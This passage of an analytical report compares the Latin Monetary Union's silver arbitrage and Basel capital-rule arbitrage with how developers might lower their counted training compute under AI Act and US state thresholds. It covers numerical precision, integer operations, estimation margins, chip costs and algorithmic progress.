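| Late 1885 | Belgium accepts terms for redeeming its coins | 12 years 3 months |

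Hardly any silver reached the French mint in 1872, so the rush had lasted at most about eight months when the government first acted, and the indemnity had limited what it could do throughout that time. The quotas followed within five months and removed most of the dealers' opportunity. Governments took much longer to agree on a complete stop, and longer still to agree on who should pay for the existing coins.

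These measures ended the trade by closing the mint to dealers, but left the legal ratio at 15.5. The gap between the legal and market ratios then grew because the largest buyer of silver at a fixed price had withdrawn. At London prices, the market ratio rose from about 15.9 in 1873 to 17.9 in 1876 and 20 in 1885. A dealer who could still have silver coined would have made far more at the later ratios than in 1873.

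The United States tried to revive the system at an international conference in Paris in August 1878. American supporters of silver wanted a ratio of 16 to 1, while France preferred 15.5. Meissner points out that if both mints had been open at different ratios, dealers could have traded metal between them, leaving France with silver and the United States with gold. He found that the two countries could barely have maintained a common ratio of 15.5, though they could have done so comfortably under Flandreau's estimates of the metal stocks. Germany refused to attend, and the conference ended without an agreement.

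### The coins left behind

The existing five-franc pieces remained legal tender in the countries that had issued them, at a face value well above that of their silver. They kept their face value because nobody could have more of them made. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives compared their role to that of small change and warned that if coinage resumed, speculators would again try to replace gold with silver.

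Cleveland's *Message from the President of the United States* (1886) includes American diplomats' reports on the dispute over these coins. On 28 May 1885 more than 20,000 French officials counted the money in their offices. From this count the government estimated that silver made up about 31 percent of the gold and silver in circulation, up from 26 percent in 1878 and 2 percent in 1868. The 1868 figure is far below Flandreau's estimates for the period, so counts of this kind may have missed silver that people kept at home. The silver coins in France included about 465 million francs' worth from Belgium and about 435 million from Italy.

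George Walker, the American consul-general in Paris, explained that the treaty of 1865 had no clause on redemption because nobody had imagined that silver would lose value against gold. Europe was then sending silver to India to pay for cotton during the American Civil War, and people distrusted gold rather than silver.

The Belgian delegates argued in 1885 that their government had never promised to maintain the coins' value, because its mint had struck them for private individuals. The other members replied that after free coinage ended, governments had coined limited amounts of depreciated silver for their own account, and so had at least a moral duty to spare their allies the loss. They had a point about the profit, since in 1876 the silver in France's quota of 54 million francs would have cost only about 47 million on the market. The quotas had passed the dealers' gain to whichever government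 used them. But the argument was weaker for the coins of 1873 and earlier, which Belgium had struck under rules that every member accepted. The final compromise, under which Belgium formally redeemed only half of its coins, fell between the two positions.

### The papal coins

Accounts of the union often mention another abuse, by the Papal States, which Laughlin lists as joining in June 1866. It involved small silver coins and did not depend on the market ratio. A two-lire piece contained 8.35 grams of pure silver, while two francs' worth of five-franc pieces contained 9 grams. Issuing the small coins therefore saved a government about 7 percent of the silver. Dealers could not make this gain because only governments could issue such coins. The treaty limited each country's issue to six francs per inhabitant.

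CoinWeek's *A Brief History of the Latin Monetary Union and Its Coins* reports that the papal treasury, under Giacomo Antonelli, struck far more silver coins than the treaty allowed. The excess in 1866 equaled Belgium's entire output that year. There is little evidence for the claim in some accounts that the treasury also secretly reduced the silver content. Stash of Coins' catalogue entry *2 Lire* lists the coins of 1866 to 1870 as 83.5 percent silver, exactly the union's standard for small silver coins. On a collectors' forum, TD questioned the story in *Fineness of 1866 era Papal States coins*, and another collector replied that some of the coins were 90 percent silver and later ones 83.5 percent. Such a change would have brought the coins into line with the treaty.

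## What this kind of arbitrage requires

Dealers could profit from the French mint only while five conditions held together:

1. Two inputs did the same job. Silver and gold coins both paid debts.
2. The law gave each input a weight. One kilogram of gold counted for as much as 15.5 kilograms of silver.
3. The inputs exchanged at a different rate outside the law, such as 15.9 to 1 in 1873.
4. People were free to switch between them, because the mint coined whatever metal they brought.
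5. The gain was larger than the cost of switching, which included mint charges, freight and lost interest.

The union ended the trade by removing the freedom to switch.

Nothing in the list is specific to metal, so the same test works for any law that adds unlike things together. Legal scholars would call the result regulatory arbitrage, but they use the term loosely. *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) traces the term to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation and finds little agreement on what it covers. Writers on AI often have competition between countries in mind, as Lancieri (2025) does in *AI regulation*. A company might, for example, move to a country with looser rules. The silver trade suggests a narrower kind of arbitrage, in which a developer stays under the same law and changes what goes into the total.

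### Swapping inputs to lower the count

Suppose a developer wants an AI model with capability q, which depends on the amounts x1 and x2 of two inputs:

q = f(x1, x2)

The law adds up the inputs, gives the second one a weight of r, and imposes duties when the total exceeds a limit T:

x1 + r·x2 > T

Let s be the number of units of the first input that one unit of the second can replace without changing the model's capability. If the developer adds one unit of the second input and removes s units of the first, the legal count changes by r − s. This swap lowers the count if s is larger than r, and the reverse swap lowers it if s is smaller. If s equals r, neither swap helps, because the legal weight matches the rate at which the inputs actually substitute for each other.

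The swap also has a price. If the inputs cost p1 and p2 per unit, each swap adds p2 − s·p1 to the bill. A developer whose plan is E units over the limit needs E ÷ (s − r) swaps to get back to it, assuming s is larger than r. The total extra cost is therefore

E × (p2 − s·p1) ÷ (s − r)

The developer saves money by making the change when this cost is less than D, the cost of the duties it avoids. A wider gap between s and r lowers the cost of the change because the developer needs fewer swaps.

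In this invented example, the limit is 100 units, and the law counts inputs A and B equally, so r is 1. One unit of B does the work of 1.25 units of A. A unit of A costs $1 million and a unit of B costs $1.5 million, so the same capability costs more with B. The duties cost $15 million per model.

A developer planning to use 110 units of A could instead use 60 units of A and 40 of B. Capability stays the same, since 60 + 1.25 × 40 = 110, but the legal count falls to 100, which does not exceed the limit. The bill rises by $10 million, from $110 million to $120 million, but the developer avoids $15 million of duties.

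| Planned units of A | Mix that brings the count to 100 | Extra cost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | no change needed | none | keep the plan, no duties |
| 105 | 80 A, 20 B | $5 million | swap |
| 110 | 60 A, 40 B | $10 million | swap |
| 115 | 40 A, 60 B | $15 million | either |
| 120 | 20 A, 80 B | $20 million | keep the plan, accept the duties |
| 130 | none | | keep the plan, accept the duties |

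In the last row even 100 units of B, with no A at all, would give only 125 units' worth of capability.

The example holds s constant, but s is rarely constant for real inputs. Developers usually make the easiest replacements first, so each further one costs more. The first few can cost almost nothing, because a developer already using the cheapest mix of two inputs loses very little by changing it slightly.

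If B cost $1.2 million a unit instead of $1.5 million, it would be the cheaper way to train any model, and developers would use it even without the law. The legal count for a given capability would still fall, but only as a side effect of the savings. Arbitrage in the strict sense means accepting a worse or more expensive mix because of how the law counts it.

Heim and Koessler (2024) make a similar distinction in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They regard compute as hard to circumvent because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a less capable and therefore less risky model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler treat this as gradual technical progress rather than evasion. In this report's terms, they doubt the first of the five conditions, that developers have a good substitute for the operations the law counts.

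Heim and Koessler's argument holds for a given model design and training algorithm, but developers can change both. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. When they wrote, fine-tuning, one of these improvements, usually took about 1 percent as much compute as the main run. Good substitutes for training compute therefore existed, but any competent developer would already be using methods that took so little compute. To get a model under a threshold, a developer needs further substitutes that it would not otherwise have chosen, and their cost is much harder to estimate.

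The developer also faces constraints that input prices do not reflect. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer identified legal, professional, ethical and political constraints on regulatory arbitrage, as well as transaction costs, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019). The European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold is a legal constraint. If the developer in the example expected a 50% chance of designation, the swap would save only $7.5 million on average, and it would no longer be worth changing a plan for 110 units.

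### Clustering below the line

With duties of $15 million, every developer in the example that planned between 100 and 115 units would choose exactly 100. Developers with larger plans would keep them and accept the duties. Regulators would see a cluster of models at the limit and none just above it. Economists call a sudden jump in cost at a legal threshold a "notch" and the resulting cluster "bunching." A well-known example from hardware is Nvidia's chips for China, which the company designed to fall just under American export limits.

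The width of the empty stretch depends on the cost of the duties. In California, a company with revenues below $500 million has only the lighter duties. If those duties cost $5 million, such a company would change its plans only if it had intended to use between 100 and 105 units.

A cluster of models just below the line is weak evidence of arbitrage on its own. Some developers might give up a little capability by training a slightly smaller model to stay below the line. The law would then have changed what they built, whereas arbitrage leaves the product much the same. Several companies might also settle on similar budgets for commercial reasons. A gap just above the line is harder to explain without the law, although errors in estimating compute could blur it. To tell whether developers used arbitrage or built less capable models, a regulator would also need to compare the capabilities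 of models just below the line with those of models above it.

### The mint and the threshold compared

The mint paid dealers according to the legal value of their metal, so they brought it the metal that the law overvalued. Developers would have the opposite incentive under a compute threshold. The threshold imposes obligations based on the compute counted, so they would turn to whatever the law undercounts.

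| | Open mint | Compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What the law does | Requires the mint to coin all the metal people bring, at a fixed rate | Classifies a model and pays nobody |
| Source of the gain | Nearly riskless profit on the metal | Cost of the duties avoided |
| Who can gain | Anyone, on every coin | Only developers whose plans are near the line |
| Effect on the gap | Trading pushes the market ratio back towards 15.5 | No automatic correction |

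The dealer didn't have to forecast anything, but a developer has to choose its inputs before it knows how well the finished model will work. If the substitute turns out worse than expected, the developer may lose more in sales than it saves by avoiding the legal duties.

A dealer who brought twice as much silver made twice the profit, but a developer can avoid the duties on a model only once, however much compute it uses. In any year, few companies are likely to plan a model close to 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Even if all of them changed their plans, they would save no more than the cost of the duties on those few models.

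A compute threshold is more vulnerable to arbitrage than the mint was because it lacks the correction that the silver market provided. Dealers who bought silver raised its price, which narrowed the gap they were exploiting. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage generally has no such effect. In one of his examples, a bank can own a $100 share or hold a derivative, a contract that gives it the same gains and losses. Capital rules add $1 to the cost of the share and 50 cents to the cost of the derivative. The 50-cent difference remains until someone changes the rules, no matter how many banks choose the derivative.

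Likewise, when a developer switches to an input that a compute threshold undercounts, the law keeps counting that input the same way. If many developers switched, they might bid up the input's price and make the change less attractive. But they would also get better at using it, as banks did with arbitrage after the 1988 Basel Accord, and that would make the change cheaper for the next developer.

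### Bank capital, a case without a mint

The Basel Accord of 1988 set minimum capital for international banks. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The accord gave each broad class of assets a risk weight and required capital of at least 8 percent of the weighted total. An ordinary business loan had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent, whether the borrower was financially strong or weak.

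The mint bought silver at a fixed price, but nobody bought assets at these weights. A bank could still save capital, which is expensive, by choosing assets that were riskier than their weights implied. The oldest method was to make riskier loans within the same class, which earned more interest and required no more capital.

Jackson, Furfine and colleagues (1999), in *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, reviewed the evidence on behalf of the Basel Committee, which had written the accord. They could not establish whether banks had shifted to riskier loans within a class, because the available data did not measure risk at that level. They found clearer evidence on securitisation, in which a bank sells loans to a separate company that pays for them by issuing securities. By March 1998 the ten largest American banking groups had about $200 billion of such securitisations outstanding, excluding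 mortgages, equal to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans.

Banks had other reasons to securitise loans, but the saving in capital could be large. A bank might sell $100 of good loans and promise to cover the first $4 of losses. The rules required $4 of capital for this promise, instead of $8 for the loans. If losses were unlikely to exceed $4, the bank had halved its capital requirement while keeping nearly all the risk. Average capital ratios in the main industrial countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, but Jackson and colleagues concluded that arbitrage had begun to make the ratios less meaningful for some banks. They also found that financial innovation was rapidly making these transactions cheaper.

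*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) measured a later version of the practice. Banks set up companies called conduits, which bought long-term assets such as mortgages and paid for them with short-term debt, often due within 30 days. By July 2007 conduits had about $1.3 trillion of this debt outstanding. Investors considered it safe because the bank that set up the conduit usually guaranteed repayment.

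The capital rules distinguished between two kinds of guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and it needed as much capital as if it owned the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, it had to repay investors only if the assets were not in default, and until 2004 most regulators required no capital for this. Banks defined default so narrowly that the debt almost always fell due before the assets could count as in default, so the two guarantees covered nearly the same risk.

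| How the bank backed $100 of assets | Capital required |
|---|---|
| Owning the assets or giving a credit guarantee | $8.00 |
| Liquidity guarantee, most countries before 2004 | none |
| Liquidity guarantee, United States from 2004 | $0.80 |
| Liquidity guarantee, Basel II standard method | $1.60 |

The figures assume a risk weight of 100 percent. In the silver rush of 1873, the legal and market ratios of silver to gold differed by less than 3 percent. By contrast, the law here treated one guarantee as carrying the full risk and a nearly equivalent one as carrying little or none.

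Acharya and colleagues estimated that avoiding the capital requirement saved banks about 0.4 percent of a conduit's assets each year. Conduits earned only about 0.1 percent, judging by the few banks that published figures. If banks had had to hold full capital against it, a conduit would have lost about 0.3 percent a year. These rough calculations suggest that many conduits would not have existed without the difference in legal treatment.

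Banks' use of guarantees supports this explanation. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees, but not of credit guarantees, which saved no capital. The link was weak and statistically insignificant when Acharya and colleagues used the official capital ratio instead of equity. They had expected this, since conduits made the official ratio look better than the bank's true position. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators required full capital for conduit assets, banks sponsored no conduits. Partnoy cites similar findings for trust-preferred securities, which banks short of capital used more than others.

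When investors stopped renewing the debt in August 2007, the guarantees returned most of the losses to the banks. Acharya and colleagues estimated that the sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value. They calculated that full capital requirements would have made the 30 largest sponsors hold another $69 billion, or 6.1 percent of the capital they had. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank and the first to need a rescue, would have needed additional capital equal to 80 percent of what it had.

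The conduits show that arbitrage can become very large without a mint or any other guaranteed buyer. They are a less reliable guide to how large it might become under a compute threshold, because capital rules impose a cost on every dollar of assets. A bank therefore saved money on each loan it moved into a conduit, whereas a developer gains only by getting below the threshold.

Regulators responded first by making the weights more precise. The Basel Committee proposed a replacement for the accord in June 1999 and issued it, as Basel II, in June 2004, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*. The new standard method required some capital for liquidity guarantees, but only a fifth as much as for assets the bank owned. American banks were still under the old accord when the crisis began in 2007.

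Basel II also created a new opportunity for arbitrage by letting some banks calculate risk weights with their own models. A BIS summary of the later Basel III reforms acknowledges that banks had an incentive to minimise the weights their models produced. The reforms limited how much capital a bank could save by using its own models. They also added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposure and ignores risk weights, so a bank can't improve it by moving from one class of asset to another.

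A rule without weights still depends on what goes into the total. American banks already faced a leverage test before the crisis, and it covered conduits that appeared in their accounts. Most large banks removed their conduits from the accounts by selling notes to outside investors, who would absorb the expected losses. Past default rates were so low that notes worth about 0.1 percent of a conduit's assets were enough.

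## Numerical precision and the weight given to each operation

A computer can do the same arithmetic with more or less precise numbers, and the less precise version costs less to run. A law that counts operations therefore has to decide whether a less precise multiplication counts as much as a more precise one, which sets a legal ratio between the two.

### Number formats

The precision of a calculation is the number of bits (binary digits) used to store each number. A floating-point format uses one bit for the sign, some for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and the rest for its digits. With fewer bits, the format can represent fewer values, so the computer must round more coarsely.

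| Format | Possible bit patterns | π after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 4.3 billion | 3.1415927 |
| 16-bit | 65,536 | 3.140625 |
| 8-bit, with three bits for digits | 256 | 3.25 |
| 4-bit | 16 | 3 |

Chips that work with 4-bit numbers usually group them into small blocks and store a scaling factor for each block, so a model is not limited to 16 values overall. Neural networks tolerate rounding well because they add up many products, and the errors partly cancel out. Developers commonly mix formats, using few bits for the large matrix multiplications that make up nearly all the computation and more bits for the few steps that are sensitive to rounding.

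Using fewer bits reduces the work a chip does for each operation in two ways. A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the digits in both numbers removes about three quarters of the work. The chip also moves half as much data. According to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, each halving of precision typically doubles the number of operations per second on the same hardware.

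### Chip speeds and the market ratio

Manufacturers often quote speeds that assume sparsity, meaning that the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. According to a footnote in the H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024), the speeds halve without it. The table gives speeds without sparsity, in units of 10^15 operations per second. They come from Nvidia's published specifications for the H100, Blackwell and Rubin, and from AMD's for the MI355X and the MI455X, which AMD launched in July 2026.

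| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit speed ÷ 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none listed | 2 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 5 | 10.1 | 2 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 4.4 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 4 |

An hour on a rented chip costs the same whatever the chip calculates, so the last column is also a price ratio. One 16-bit operation cost as much as two 8-bit operations on the older chips, but costs as much as four or more on the newest ones, because manufacturers have sped up low-precision arithmetic far more than other arithmetic. Rubin's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 0.13 on the same scale, about 1/270 of its 4-bit speed.

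### The equal-counting rule

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision." This rule sets a legal ratio of 1 to 1 between operations whose market prices differ by a factor of two, four or more.

The American state laws don't mention precision. California, New York and Illinois share a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and no weights appear in AGORA's copy of the California statute, in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) or in the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted Illinois law as closely tracking the other two. The natural reading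 of all three is that each operation counts once, however many bits it uses.

The next table shows what 10^25 operations would cost on H100 chips, assuming 40 percent utilisation and a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language-model training between 20 and 60 percent.

| Precision | Chip-hours | Cost | Legal count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 104 million | $207 million | 10^25 |
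| 16-bit | 7.0 million | $14 million | 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 3.5 million | $7 million | 10^25 |

The 8-bit figure is a little optimistic. Memory and communication don't speed up as much as arithmetic, and some steps stay at higher precision, so utilisation may fall. At 30 percent utilisation instead of 40, the 8-bit run would cost about $9.4 million.

### Which way the incentive points

When every operation counts equally, a developer cannot get under the threshold by training with cheaper, lower-precision operations. Lower precision brings the developer to the threshold sooner, because $14 million buys 10^25 operations at 16 bits but twice as many at 8 bits.

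Developers whose plans are far from the threshold will choose whatever precision gives them the most capability for their money. But the law limits the number of operations regardless of their precision, so a developer just above the threshold would need more precise and more expensive arithmetic to get the same capability from fewer operations.

By switching from 8-bit to 16-bit operations, a developer could reduce its operation count by a factor of s, which here is the number of 8-bit operations that one 16-bit operation can replace without changing the model's capability. If s is 1.05, a developer planning 1.05 × 10^25 operations at 8 bits could train an equally capable model with 10^25 operations at 16 bits, which does not exceed the European threshold. The table gives the result for several assumed values of s, at the H100 prices above.

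| Assumed s | Largest 8-bit plan that fits under the threshold after a full switch | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.02 × 10^25 | $6.9 million |
| 1.05 | 1.05 × 10^25 | $6.7 million |
| 1.10 | 1.10 × 10^25 | $6.3 million |
| 1.25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | $5.3 million |

A developer closer to the threshold could switch only part of the run to 16-bit arithmetic. If s is 1.05 and the planned run is 1.02 × 10^25 operations, the developer would need to perform 40 percent of the final total in 16-bit arithmetic, at an extra cost of about $2.7 million.

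At the American threshold of 10^26, all these costs are ten times as high. A full switch with s at 1.05 would cost about $67 million and would help only developers whose planned runs were no more than 5 percent over the threshold. Those developers could instead cut 5 percent from the run, which would save money and lose little capability by the industry's standards. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to five-fold a year, and at that pace growth of 5 percent takes about 12 days.

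### How much more a precise operation achieves

The evidence suggests that s is close to 1, at least at higher precisions. Erben and colleagues write that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. They describe 16-bit as the industry standard among developers that disclose their methods, and 8-bit as promising, citing work by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chipmakers have since gone below 8 bits. Nvidia's specifications for Rubin list a separate speed for 4-bit training, so the company evidently expects customers to train models that way.

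Rounding is much coarser at 8 or 4 bits, so we can't assume that the difference stays as marginal as it is between 32 and 16 bits. On an H100, a 16-bit operation costs twice as much as an 8-bit one. If it also did more than twice the work, 16-bit training would be the cheaper way to reach any given capability. So if a developer has chosen 8-bit training to save money, s, the work done by a 16-bit operation relative to an 8-bit one, must be below 2. Switching to 16 bits therefore can't bring that developer's plan under the 10^25 threshold if it uses more than 2 × 10^25 operations.

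On Rubin the ceiling rises to 4.4, but switching also costs more. If s were as high as 2, a developer could replace 2 × 10^25 operations at 8 bits with 10^25 at 16 bits, but its computing bill would more than double. If s were 1.05, the bill would be about 4.2 times as high.

Here, unlike at the mint, a wider gap between the legal and market ratios makes arbitrage less profitable. A dealer made more money as the market ratio moved away from 15.5, because the law made gold and silver coins interchangeable in paying debts. A compute law cannot set how much an operation contributes to a model, so when 16-bit operations become more expensive relative to 8-bit ones, a developer pays more to switch to them and gains nothing extra.

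### Integer arithmetic

The word "floating-point" may leave a more promising gap. The AI Act measures compute in floating-point operations, whereas the state laws also count operations on integers, or whole numbers. The H100 chip multiplies 8-bit integers as fast as 8-bit floating-point numbers. If a court read the AI Act literally, it would give integer operations zero weight.

Leaving integer operations out of the count would matter far more than a small difference in quality between 8 and 16 bits. Computing a model's predictions takes about a third of the operations in training. A developer that did only this part in integers could carry out 1.4 × 10^25 operations and report about 9.3 × 10^24.

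The argument has weaknesses. Under the guidelines, providers should count "all operations" equally, and the Commission could designate the model anyway. Integers are also awkward for the rest of training, where numbers vary widely in size. Nvidia's published table for Rubin lists no integer speed, so the method may become less practical on new hardware. Still, the states' wording avoids the problem with no apparent drawback.

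### Weighting operations by bit length

A law could instead weight each operation in proportion to its bit length, as American chip export rules do when they measure a processor's performance. If a 16-bit operation counted as one, an 8-bit operation would count as half and a 4-bit operation as a quarter.

| Rule | Operations allowed at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
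| Weighting by bit length | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

The case for weighting operations by precision is that it tracks hardware use more closely. On an H100, the weighted limits of 10^25 operations at 16 bits and 2 × 10^25 at 8 bits both correspond to 7 million chip-hours. But they match only because the H100 does 8-bit arithmetic exactly twice as fast as 16-bit. On Rubin, 2 × 10^25 operations at 8 bits would take less than half as long as 10^25 at 16 bits. A legal ratio of 2 to 1 would have matched the hardware for several generations of chips and then gone out of date, much as the Latin Monetary Union's 15.5 to 1 ratio between silver and gold did.

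Weighting would also give developers a much larger opportunity to lower their legal count than equal counting does. If s is again 1.05, a developer planning 1.9 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits could switch to just under 2 × 10^25 operations at 8 bits, which would bring its legal count slightly below 10^25. On H100 chips, its bill would fall from about $27 million to $14 million. Because the cheaper method would also have the lower count, developers would adopt it without considering the law, and the threshold would in effect rise every time the industry moved to fewer bits.

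Weighting operations by energy would change the count even more. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that reduces each of a model's weights to a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. By their calculation, a 16-bit multiplication and addition together use 7.66 picojoules, while the BitNet equivalent uses 0.20. They suggest that the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token could fall to 0.16 for such a model. A training run that would otherwise count as 10^25 operations would then count as about 2.6 × 10^23. This seems inconsistent with their advice to count the operations a developer actually performs. BitNet still performs the additions, so that count would fall by at most half.

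If operations at very low precision turn out to be much less useful, counting all operations equally will bring some models under the law that are weaker than their totals suggest. In Europe, the provider could at least argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. For a threshold meant to select models for closer scrutiny, covering some weaker models is probably a better error than missing very capable ones.

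### The 30 percent margin

Changing the precision reduces the count by little compared with the uncertainty in it. The Commission's 30 percent margin is a share of the reported figure, so a provider that reports 10^25 operations must believe that the true total lies between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^25. A true total of 10^25 could be reported as anything from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25.

The cost band around the mint ratio, from about 15.3 to 15.9, was much narrower than the Commission's margin, reaching only 1.3 percent below the legal ratio and 2.6 percent above it. The mint's band discouraged arbitrage, whereas the Commission's margin may let a developer fall below the threshold without changing its training. A developer would have little reason to spend $6.7 million on more exact arithmetic to remove 5 percent of the operations when an honest choice between estimation methods could make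 a similar difference.

For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a more detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6 percent. They also cite research in which estimates based on hardware and on model design usually agreed but sometimes differed by up to a factor of two.

A provider's estimate has to reflect its best judgement, and the margin does not allow it to subtract 30 percent from a total it knows. The Commission also expects the provider to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends also requiring itemised reports that outsiders can audit, since developers could otherwise exploit the leeway in estimates.

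Precision can also cause an error far outside the margin. The Commission's hardware formula uses each chip's peak speed but doesn't specify the number format. In one of its examples, a language model took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, and the Commission used the 16-bit speed and a utilisation of 50 percent to calculate 6.5 × 10^23 operations. If the developer had trained at 8 bits with the same utilisation, the true total would have been about 1.3 × 10^24. On Rubin, using the 16-bit speed for 8-bit training would understate the total by a factor of 4.4.

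Erben and colleagues recommend using the chip's speed for the format in which the developer trained the model. If jobs in several formats share the same chips and can't be separated, they would use the speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total. Auditors would also need a rule for multiplications by zero. Casper and colleagues would count them if the hardware carries them out, while Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters. If half the parameters are zero, counting these multiplications could double the total.

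## Falling hardware prices and better algorithms

The market price of silver fell slightly below the mint's price in 1867, but dealers profited only when they took metal to the mint. Similar changes affect compute thresholds. Chips get cheaper, and developers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, usually for reasons unrelated to the law.

Cheaper chips bring more developers over the threshold, because a training run of 10^25 operations still counts as 10^25 when its price halves. But better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model, so developers can later build an equally capable one without reaching the threshold.

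### Cheaper chips

Since 2023, the performance bought by each dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch divided the combined computing power of the chips sold by their inflation-adjusted cost. Growth was only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100 percent a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most of the spending.

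The table's figures are based on the earlier estimate of $14 million for 10^25 16-bit operations on rented H100 chips, and on the assumption that rental prices fall as fast as performance per dollar improves.

| Years after the starting point | Cost of 10^25 operations | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $14 million | $140 million |
| 1 | $9.4 million | $94 million |
| 3 | $4.2 million | $42 million |
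| 5 | $1.9 million | $19 million |

This projection is rough because Epoch AI used purchase prices and peak speeds, not rents and the speeds developers achieve in practice. Costs also differ between companies. By late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Part of Google's advantage comes from the method, which prices its chips at what Google pays to have them made. An outside customer would probably pay more.

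The 49 percent figure also understates how quickly some developers approach the thresholds. Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. The laws count both equally, so a developer who moves from 16 to 8 bits gets about twice as many legally counted operations from the same measured performance.

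Still, most of the growth in training compute came from companies spending more, and only part of it from cheaper chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which implies that operations per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year.

### How many models exceed 10^25 operations

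Epoch AI identified 33 models publicly disclosed up to mid-2025 that were probably trained with at least 10^25 operations. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out. The count treats a base model and its fine-tuned variants as one.

Many of these estimates are uncertain because developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Where possible, it calculated compute from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the chips and training time. For some of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of those models, the Chinese Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but its benchmark scores implied 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly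 put it above the European threshold.

The list is now well out of date. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that during 2024 companies announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 operations. At that pace the total would be about 70 by December 2026.

That is close to an earlier forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which gave a median of 77 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306 for the later date. Kumar and Manning projected how much compute the industry would devote to training each year, then divided it among models of different sizes in line with past patterns. In their forecast, the number of new models above the threshold rises every year because the largest training runs keep growing while the threshold stays fixed. They expect 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of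 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. It projects the size of that run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time, then uses the historical distribution to estimate how far below it the year's other models will fall. Its median forecast reaches about 80 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2028, roughly a year earlier than Kumar and Manning's forecast reaches that number. It covers only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set records. Changing the assumptions about hardware efficiency made little difference to the forecast, partly because future investment is much harder to predict.

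As training compute rises, different companies have a reason to consider avoiding the threshold. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the European threshold, so a small adjustment would not bring it under the limit. The developers who might adjust their plans are the smaller ones now reaching 10^25 for the first time, for whom the duties are a larger burden. Heim and Koessler regard this growing burden on less well-resourced companies as a reason to raise a threshold over time.

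### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, a capability that took C operations takes C ÷ g^t operations after t years. The term "algorithmic progress" is slightly misleading, since much of the gain may come from better training data.

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho makes a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50, but he adds that his answer might vary from day to day.

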